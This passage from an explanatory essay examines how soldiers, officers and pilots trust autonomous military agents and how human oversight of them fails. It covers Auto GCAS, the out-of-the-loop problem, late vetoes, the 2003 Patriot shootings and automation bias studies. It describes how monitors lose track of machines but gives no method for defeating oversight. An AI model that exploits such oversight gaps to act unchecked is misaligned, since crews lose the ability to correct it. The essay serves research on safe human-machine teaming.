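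A third questionnaire asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. The average answer was between 70% and 80%, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for 90% or 100% accuracy. If an agent's confidence figures are accurate, a soldier who acts whenever it reports 75% will act on a wrong report one time in four. The discrepancy may be partly because the questions covered several stages of an attack, and a mistake in searching for a target does less harm than a mistake in firing at it. The fourth questionnaire asked ten soldiers similar questions under stricter and looser rules for opening fire. These groups are too small to set a threshold for any real weapon, as Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge.

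The officers in Lushenko's study also trusted a technology under international regulation about 0.09 more than one with no regulation. US regulation scored almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Although Lushenko stresses international regulation, the safer conclusion is that officers want the technology regulated, whether by the US or internationally. They may partly want to protect themselves, since Lushenko suggests that outside rules could spread the blame when something goes wrong.

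It made little difference to the officers whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space. They also did not trust it more when they learned that China or Russia had adopted it, although fear of falling behind is a common argument for building such systems.

### A force multiplier but not a "battle buddy"

The soldiers in the Armaments Center study generally encouraged the development of autonomous weapons. They expected the weapons to be a force multiplier, letting the same number of soldiers achieve more, and hoped they would improve soldiers' survival and reduce their workload. They did not see the machines as possible "battle buddies" (comrades who look out for each other), teammates or substitutes for human fighters.

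Some of their reasons were practical. They worried about malfunctions, bad weather, flat batteries and lost network connections, and they doubted that an agent could adapt to an unexpected situation. They also expected to have to stay near the machine and watch it more carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of a lower workload and the US Army's plan to have fewer than one soldier per system.

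Airline pilots object more strongly, because the proposal they face would remove a person. Kranich, Sen and Pötters surveyed 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots online for *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (2026). On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 2.12 for leaving one pilot alone during the cruise and 1.59 for flying the whole trip with one pilot. Overall, 101 of the 125 (81%) rejected reduced crews.

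Pilots who dislike the idea may have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire, but only a very large bias would overturn the result. If pilots overall were evenly split, opponents would have had to respond at more than four times the rate of everyone else to produce these numbers.

The pilots' written answers explain much of the resistance. They valued automation as support but not as a replacement for a second pilot, for much the same reasons their unions give. Those who trusted automation more were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But trust did not remove the objection, because a pilot can be confident that the autopilot works and still want another person there when something else fails.

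Pilots might also be protecting their jobs. Kranich and colleagues found no significant relationship between worry about job security and acceptance. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because their measure of job insecurity was not very reliable and some pilots may not admit to the motive, even to themselves.

The soldiers and pilots both want the help, but both resist the idea that the machine can stand in for a person. The crew of the armoured vehicle would probably welcome an agent that searches the thermal images, but be more reluctant to let it replace a human driver. A driver also takes turns standing guard at night, and the soldiers had little confidence that an agent could provide security.

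### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future US officers at universities. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that the cadets trusted AI technologies more than the senior officers did. The cadets were more willing to work with a technology that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed greatly to the mission. According to Lushenko, misplaced optimism does not explain their greater trust.

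Responsibility could explain the difference. Officers at a war college have typically commanded troops and had to answer for their mistakes, while cadets have mostly read about doing so. A false positive rate in a questionnaire probably means something more concrete to someone who has had to investigate a strike on the wrong building. Senior officers also belong to organisations that tend to be cautious about new equipment, especially when it threatens established ways of working.

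Another explanation is that younger people are used to such technology. Walter Davis, a retired US Army general working in the aviation industry, predicted in Cox (2018), *The Army Wants Autonomous Aviation Tech. But Do Pilots Trust It?*, that the next generation would be "far more trusting than we are of autonomy". The evidence for this is mixed. Older airline pilots were less accepting of reduced crews, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.21), and the number of hours they had flown made no significant difference. The Australian trainees were among the youngest soldiers, yet almost half were reluctant to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon.

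Lushenko's cadets and senior officers differ in age, rank and experience, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. If responsibility makes officers cautious, the cadets will become more cautious as they are promoted, but if the difference is generational, they will still be as tolerant of misidentified targets when they take command. Responsibility seems the more plausible explanation, because the two groups differed in how many errors they would accept for the sake of the mission, and command experience ought to change that kind of judgement. Researchers would have to follow the same cadets for years to be sure.

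### Opinions about imaginary machines

Nearly all of these people were judging a machine they had only read about, and small changes in a description can change the answer. Among the Australian trainees, 27 were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even with a robot that a human fully controlled. Their army already has vehicles with remotely operated gun turrets, which fit that description, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt any of the trainees would refuse to serve with one. The word "robot" seems to have put some of them off. Galliott and Wyatt also cite a 2016 study of the American public by Michael Horowitz, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

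The samples are a problem too. Lushenko used officers who were available at two colleges, and Mezzacappa and colleagues could collect little information about who their soldiers were. The military respondents were nearly all American or Australian. They answered between 2019 and 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and without the fear and lack of sleep that affect judgement in combat.

For these reasons, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that willingness falls when a machine makes lethal decisions alone is more reliable, because it appeared among Australian trainees, senior US officers and ordinary soldiers, in studies with quite different methods. The preference for precision is also fairly reliable. Lushenko varied precision at random, so differences in who responded cannot explain the officers' higher trust in precise systems. The demand for an emergency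 stop comes mainly from the soldiers' written answers, but it is consistent with the officers' preference for shared control. The difference between cadets and commanders is more tentative, since it comes from comparing two convenience samples.

Measuring trust accurately would not be enough to predict what people do. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. People may also welcome an agent and then use it badly. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at West Point have tested whether the pressure of battle makes military personnel more likely to trust an AI's faulty advice, which a questionnaire about whether people want an agent cannot determine.

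### How fighter pilots accepted a machine that takes the controls

Fighter pilots have had to form an opinion about a real system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is closer to automation than to a teammate because it has only one narrow job. But it acts without waiting for approval, which many survey respondents would not have wanted a weapon to do.

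The US Air Force needed an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) because pilots kept flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. A tight turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's brain to make the pilot pass out. A conscious pilot may be concentrating on a target or have lost track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. Earlier systems raised too many false alarms, and they only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not respond to.

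Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. Pilots can also switch the system off, so it is useful only if they are willing to leave it on.

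The designers therefore worked hard to make it act late. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes test flights in which pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers spot pull-ups made earlier or later than the pilot intended. The engineers used these flights to work out when an automatic pull-up would stop being a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

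Suppose pilots in a certain dive would find an automatic pull-up annoying until 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could prevent a crash. The system must then act within those 1.5 seconds, because acting earlier would interrupt a competent pilot and acting later would be too late. The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not impede" second and "avoid collision" third. Avoiding collisions can reasonably come last, even in a safety device, because the system cannot prevent any if pilots switch it off for getting in their way.

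Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up to prevent a crash. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots had also seen in tests that the system was reliable, and its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. Two arrowheads on the display move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, so the pull-up does not surprise the pilot. The manoeuvre was the one pilots learn in training.

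The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the first case, a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and the system pulled the aircraft up a split second before impact. In a later case, a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The system began to recover the aircraft, and the student woke up and completed the recovery. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the student later visited the unit there that had tested the system, and they met in an auditorium named after Aaron George, a test pilot who died in 2001 in a jet without it.

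Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and the system was still in service in 2026, so the total may well be higher. More than 600 F-16s had the system by the time of Lockheed Martin's count, and the Air Force has since begun to use it on the F-35. A few of the pilots might have recovered without it, but an unconscious pilot heading for the ground fairly clearly needs it.

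Cox reports an account by Chris Van Buiten, then an executive at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, of how fighter pilots changed their minds about the computer. At first they said, "I don't trust it. I don't want it, and I like my job." After about six saves, the rescued pilots had told others about the system, and those pilots wanted it on their own aircraft. Pilots then began to ask what else it could do for them.

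Van Buiten's story is limited evidence, because he was not reporting a survey and Sikorsky belongs to Lockheed Martin. The evidence that pilots liked the system is stronger than the evidence that six saves changed their minds. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots over a year and found that they generally received it well, although some things about it reduced their trust. The test pilots' reasons for liking it had more to do with its design and what they had seen in tests than with the saves. The saves probably persuaded pilots quickly because the designers had already removed the main reason to switch the system off.

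It will be harder to win people over to other agents in this way. When Auto GCAS works, a pilot who would have died lives to tell the squadron about it, but a gunner whose agent correctly labels a distant vehicle may never learn that it was right. Auto GCAS also doesn't take over anything pilots want to do themselves, since it acts only when a pilot has failed to pull up, whereas a drone wingman or a targeting agent takes over decisions that crews regard as their own. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, expects the Air Force to need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

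Pilots who distrust Auto GCAS can switch it off and lose its protection, but accepting it also brings a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and could even use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they dare to go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before the system existed, so those who trust it too much may get into dives that it was never designed to handle.

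## How can a crew lose control of an agent that works as designed?

Auto GCAS takes the controls when a pilot has failed to act. With most autonomous agents, a person must instead watch the machine and step in when it makes a mistake. People are bad at this, and they tend to get worse as the machine improves. A crew can therefore lose control of an agent that is working as designed, because nobody understands the situation in time to stop it.

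### How a monitor falls out of the loop

Suppose an agent now searches the thermal images that the gunner in an armoured vehicle used to search by hand, and the gunner only has to watch for mistakes. For the first hour the gunner checks every label, and all of them are right. The gunner then starts answering radio messages and helping the commander with the map. This is a sensible use of time, and probably the reason the Army installed the agent. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) calls this the multitasking effect. Automation frees people for other tasks, which then draw their attention away from the automation.

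When the gunner glances back at the screen, it shows a red box labelled "enemy" but not the reasons for the label. A gunner who had been searching the images would know that the vehicle came out of a wood, was half hidden behind a wall, and looked rather like a friendly vehicle seen earlier.

The gunner's understanding then becomes outdated. The gunner can still see the red boxes but doesn't know how the vehicles got there, and so cannot predict where they will go.

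People in this state often don't realise it. Mica Endsley, who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, discusses the evidence in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). A meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness had very little to do with their scores on objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% said Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. Endsley suggests that both can be true, because drivers using Autopilot have more freedom to look around, so their awareness is sometimes better and sometimes much worse, and they cannot tell which.

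Finally, the agent labels a friendly ambulance as an enemy troop carrier. A gunner who had been searching by hand would already understand most of the situation, but one who has been monitoring the agent must work it out from almost nothing in a few seconds, and will probably take over too late. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Even trained professionals can have trouble understanding what automation is doing. Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had this problem. That count does not show how automation changed the overall risk of flying, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

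### Better agents and worse monitors

In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the human's job harder and more important, although engineers expect the opposite. Operators have to understand the automation as well as the task, while getting less practice at the task. They have less manual work for most of the day, but often more to think about when mistakes are most dangerous.

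Endsley later generalised this as the automation conundrum. As a system automates more functions, runs longer and becomes more reliable, its overseers become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

Despite the conundrum, a better agent can still make a crew safer, though the gain may be small. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and a watchful crew catches 90, so ten get through. Its successor makes only ten errors in the same number of decisions, but the crew has stopped watching closely and catches two, so eight get through. The agent's errors fall by 90%, but the errors that get through fall by only 20%, because the crew now catches one in five instead of nine in ten.

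Endsley's 2023 paper adds five ironies that are specific to AI. One is that AI is still not very intelligent, by which Endsley meant mainly that it copes badly with situations unlike those in its training data. This has aged worst, since Endsley was describing the chatbots of early 2023 and models have become far more capable. The other four should grow stronger as AI improves:

- People find a more intelligent and adaptive agent harder to understand, partly because nobody wrote the rules it follows.
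- People normally pay closer attention when they expect a machine to struggle. They do this less with a more capable agent, because they are less aware of what is going on and don't know it.
- The limits and biases of a more intelligent agent are harder to find, so people cannot tell when they should leave it switched off.
- People find it harder to judge the reliability of an agent that communicates more naturally. A fluent answer often omits clues such as where the information came from and how old it is.

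An agent that continues to learn makes all of this harder. Pilots can learn an autopilot's quirks over several years because the quirks stay the same. Suppose the gunner has discovered that the agent often mistakes tractors for missile launchers at long range. An update then corrects this error but makes the agent miss vehicles under camouflage netting, and the gunner keeps checking tractors. Endsley recommends refresher training to keep up with such changes, and tests with human users before each changed version goes into service. An army could also prevent the agent from learning during missions, so that it changes only on known dates, but then the agent could not adapt to an enemy's new camouflage until the next update.

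### A veto that comes too late

A crew can have the authority to stop an agent but too little time to do it. In a hypothetical example, the agent will fire at a target in 10 seconds unless the gunner objects. The gunner needs 3 seconds to notice the message, 8 seconds to understand what the agent is aiming at and why that target is wrong, and 2 seconds to press the button. That adds up to 13 seconds, so the veto arrives 3 seconds after the shot.

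| Arrangement | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Within 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 s | 8 s | 2 s | 13 s | No |
| Instant stop button | 3 s | 8 s | 0 s | 11 s | No |
| Loud alarm | 1 s | 8 s | 2 s | 11 s | No |
| Clearer display | 3 s | 5 s | 2 s | 10 s | Only just |
| Loud alarm and clearer display | 1 s | 5 s | 2 s | 8 s | Yes |

An emergency stop button that took no time to press would still not save the target, because the crew spends most of its response time understanding the situation. Designers therefore have the most to gain from helping the crew understand faster, although an emergency stop is easier to build and show to an inspector.

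Planning around an average is also risky. A gunner who takes 10 seconds on average will be late roughly half the time, and more often when tired or under fire. The designers could extend the window to 15 seconds, but if the target really is an enemy tank, it may well fire first.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of a nuclear attack was a false alarm. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen write that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, whereas today's automated systems make decisions in milliseconds. Petrov also understood the limits of the warning system well enough to doubt it. Someone without that knowledge could have spent the same half hour becoming more and more certain of the attack.

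### Supervising several agents

The time left to intervene is even shorter when one person supervises several agents. Suppose an operator has no alarm and looks at four agents in turn for 4 seconds each. If one starts to go wrong just after the operator looks away, 12 seconds pass before the operator looks at it again. The 13-second response then ends 25 seconds after the trouble began.

An alarm would help, but not if two agents need attention at once. Even if the operator notices both problems within 3 seconds, they need 10 seconds to understand and stop each agent in turn, so the second veto comes after 23 seconds.

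The number of vehicles an operator can manage seems to be low when the vehicles need much supervision. Rebensky and colleagues review earlier experiments in which a second vehicle helped people track targets, but three or more were difficult to manage. In another study they cite, operators controlling four vehicles were overloaded for most of the mission even in calm conditions, particularly when they had to communicate.

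Agents that do more for themselves should raise the limit. To test the effect of greater autonomy, Rebensky and colleagues gave 41 people four simulated drones each. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers, whom participants had to label as friendly, enemy or neutral before choosing a safe route for a convoy. Each participant completed a five-minute mission under each of the four settings described earlier: manual, advice, consent and veto. Under veto, the drones' labels took effect immediately, and participants could correct them afterwards. The drones missed two targets in every mission and, whenever they did the labelling, got two labels wrong.

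| Setting | Targets correctly identified | Workload (0 to 100) | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto led to similar scores, both clearly better than those under manual or advice. But under veto, participants left more wrong labels uncorrected than in any other setting, and they found fewer of the missed targets than when they did all the labelling themselves. Workload was only slightly lower under veto than under consent, and the difference was not statistically significant. There were too few route errors to rank the settings by them.

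Supervision slipped surprisingly quickly, given that five minutes is hardly long enough to get bored and the participants knew that the drones made about one mistake in ten. Trained operators might do better, since most participants had little or no experience with drones and had spent about ten minutes on the training slides. A real veto could be harder to use than the one in the experiment, where participants could correct a label at any time before the mission ended. Everyone supervised four drones, so the results don't show how performance changes with the number of drones.

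### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles, and the Army has used it since the early 1980s. A radar finds an object, a computer classifies it, and a small crew in a van oversees the result. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot as having automated operations with a human override.

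John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led a study of the shootings, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and a computer can more easily misidentify objects. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to control each step, so crews switched it on during the 1991 Gulf War. Their apparent success led the Army to rely on it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of such automation and unsuccessfully urged the Army to be cautious.

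The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic signal to check whether it was a friendly aircraft, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both airmen.

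The computer had followed its rules. Its programmers had made the description of an anti-radiation missile broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and the airmen didn't know. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The crew decided to fire, but had almost no way to discover that the computer was wrong.

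Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry puts it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The British figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, although the two figures may be measured from different moments. If the crew had only 10 seconds, they were in the same position as the gunner with the useless veto. A minute would have given them time to act, but they lacked the information to judge correctly, and studying the same symbol for longer would not have supplied it. Waiting might still have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

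Commanders then put their launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. In Hawley's account, this precaution contributed to the next shooting, on 2 April. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

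The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different version of events, given by US Central Command, which ran the war. Operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and became more confident as they heard each other's reports. The command centre then ordered the launch. In Hawley's version, the officers lost control in the strict sense, since an order to prepare turned into an order to fire, whereas in Central Command's version they meant to fire but were wrong about the target. The inquiry reports that might settle the matter are classified.

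Crews had some reason to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft. The same software would be far more trustworthy in a massed attack, when most objects on the screen would be hostile.

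The Army had not prepared crews for this. The British inquiry found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed classification problems, but that the training never covered them. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army's own inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

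Putting most of the blame on the operators would be unfair. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew can override it. Hawley had predicted trouble and so had some stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

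To regain control after the second shooting, the Air Force, which was in charge of the airspace, barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also began to teach crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. When it tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often.

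Crews can also lose track of a battle for reasons other than automation. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected safely. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The US Navy attributes the error to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Removing Patriot's automation would not have fixed these problems, and it would have left crews less able to stop ballistic missiles.

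### Can better design keep people in the loop?

The Defense Science Board thought that operators could control Patriot properly if they had more say in its actions and got new software, displays and training. There is decent evidence that better displays help. Endsley cites two meta-analyses of transparency, which means showing operators what an agent perceives, what it is trying to do and how confident it is. Transparency reduced out-of-the-loop problems and improved situation awareness. In the illustrative time budget, a clearer display and an alarm together give the gunner 2 seconds to spare.

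A clear display helps only when somebody is looking at it, as the National Academies committee points out. An alarm can attract the gunner's attention, but an agent that is confidently wrong will not trigger it. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and the British inquiry mentions no warning that the computer might be mistaken. Endsley wants agents that can recognise when they cannot handle a situation. That would help a great deal, but designers would have to test this ability as carefully as the agent's main job.

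Designers can also choose which parts of a task to automate. The committee concludes from three decades of research that people's awareness suffers least when AI helps them understand events, particularly by combining information from many sources. AI that recommends decisions can also be useful if people can easily see the basis for its advice, although the advice may still bias them. AI that carries out tasks to a person's specifications saves some work but may need extra monitoring. Awareness suffers most when AI performs a whole function, from gathering the data to taking the action. Automating only part of the function helps, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

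On this evidence, the gunner should prefer an agent that plots every vehicle's movements on a map over one that finds, identifies and engages targets on its own. But armed forces want agents largely because they can perform whole functions. A drone wingman is useful to a busy fighter pilot because it can fly a patrol without help, and the US Army cannot run more machines than it has soldiers if every machine needs a soldier to make its decisions. The division of work that is best for awareness will therefore often defeat the purpose of acquiring the agent.

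Sometimes there is no time for a person to take part, for example in defence against cyberattacks. The committee does not expect people supervising such fast systems from on the loop to catch errors before they happen, although they may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. The crew's most important decision is then whether to let the agent act alone, which it makes before the first target appears. Hawley accepts that a massed missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who had to approve each shot could not keep up. Over Iraq, where there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, crews had much better reason to make the firing decision themselves whenever the missile's flight time allowed it.

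## Why do crews come to depend on an agent, and what happens when it fails?

A crew can become dependent on an agent in three ways. The crew may stop judging the agent's advice, so that in practice the agent decides. Its members may lose skills through disuse. Or the organisation may remove the people, equipment and procedures that once did the job. Each needs a different remedy. For example, a gunner who has forgotten how to drive needs training rather than a reminder to be sceptical of the agent, but training won't help if the vehicle no longer has a steering wheel.

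### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the gunner acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at an ambulance that the agent has labelled as an enemy. In an error of omission, the gunner fails to act because the agent raised no alert, for example by not checking a wood where a tank is hiding. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes.

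In the largest experiment on this in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice pictures, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more. They usually then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

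People with some background in AI changed their answers after AI advice most often. Their estimated rate was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. The background score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

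However, changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser. It is more useful to know whether the changes were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, so knowledge of AI seems to help people choose when to follow it. A short briefing on a new agent might make a crew more confident in it before they understand its limits, but a five-point increase among civilians is weak evidence for that.

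Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

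The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% of practice pictures right against 52%, and people who know the answer are harder to mislead. The difference in bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, although five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

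This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it comes from a short exercise in which nobody was tired or in danger. The exercise also measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. A cadet who resists bad advice on a screen might still make an error of omission, such as failing to search a wood that the agent has not marked.

### Why people skip the check

Complacency, the habit of watching a machine less closely than its possible errors warrant, is often a reasonable way to save effort. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people relied too much on AI because checking took more effort than it seemed worth.

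Suppose the gunner needs ten seconds to check one of the agent's labels, and one label in 100 is wrong. The gunner must then spend 1,000 seconds on average, or about 17 minutes, to find one mistake. So it makes sense to accept almost any single label and do something more useful.

The crew is still at risk, because the agent's errors are not evenly spread. An agent that averages one error in 100 could mislabel 20 vehicles in a row if the enemy used a new kind of camouflage, and a gunner who had stopped checking would have no way to notice. Checking also keeps the gunner in practice and reveals the agent's habits, but these benefits build up over months and count for little when the gunner is deciding whether to check one label.

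People have the least reason to check an agent that is consistently good. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

People may also take more risks when an agent makes them safer. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, by two serving US officers and a researcher, gives the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that such changes in behaviour could cancel out the benefit of safety measures, though later research found the relationship more complicated. A commander who expects the agent to spot every ambush might choose a route through a valley they would otherwise have avoided. If the agent then fails, the crew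 is in more danger than if it had never had the agent.

### When a more accurate agent lets more errors through

A better agent can leave a crew less safe if the crew's attention drops far enough. In this invented example, two agents each make 1,000 decisions. One is so reliable that the person monitoring it has become complacent, while the other makes enough mistakes to keep its monitor alert.

| | Agent right 99% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
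|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 10 | 50 |
| Share the monitor catches | 30% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 3 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 7 | 5 |

The better agent makes a fifth as many errors, but a larger number get through. To do as well as the alert monitor, the complacent one would have to catch half of the ten errors. If the same person were as alert with the better agent as with the worse one, only one error would get through. Armed forces would like to combine the better agent with an alert monitor, but research on monitoring suggests that people find that alertness very hard to sustain.

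The table does not justify preferring a worse agent. The alert monitor has to pay close attention to all 1,000 decisions and has little time for anything else. The table also omits cases in which a monitor overrules the agent when it was right. The less accurate agent makes 950 right decisions, and if the alert monitor wrongly reverses just three of them, the total rises from five errors to eight. The complacent monitor, who rarely overrules the agent, would then have fewer errors.

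### Relying too little

The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado in 2003 should have doubted its computer, but wrongly overruling an agent can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

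Under-reliance may even be the more common error. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, over ten times as often as they followed wrong advice. Civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate (45.1%), so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them any more willing to take good advice.

The gap is probably much smaller than it appears from those numbers. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer after receiving it. Judging by the number of trials, this seems to have included people whose first answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

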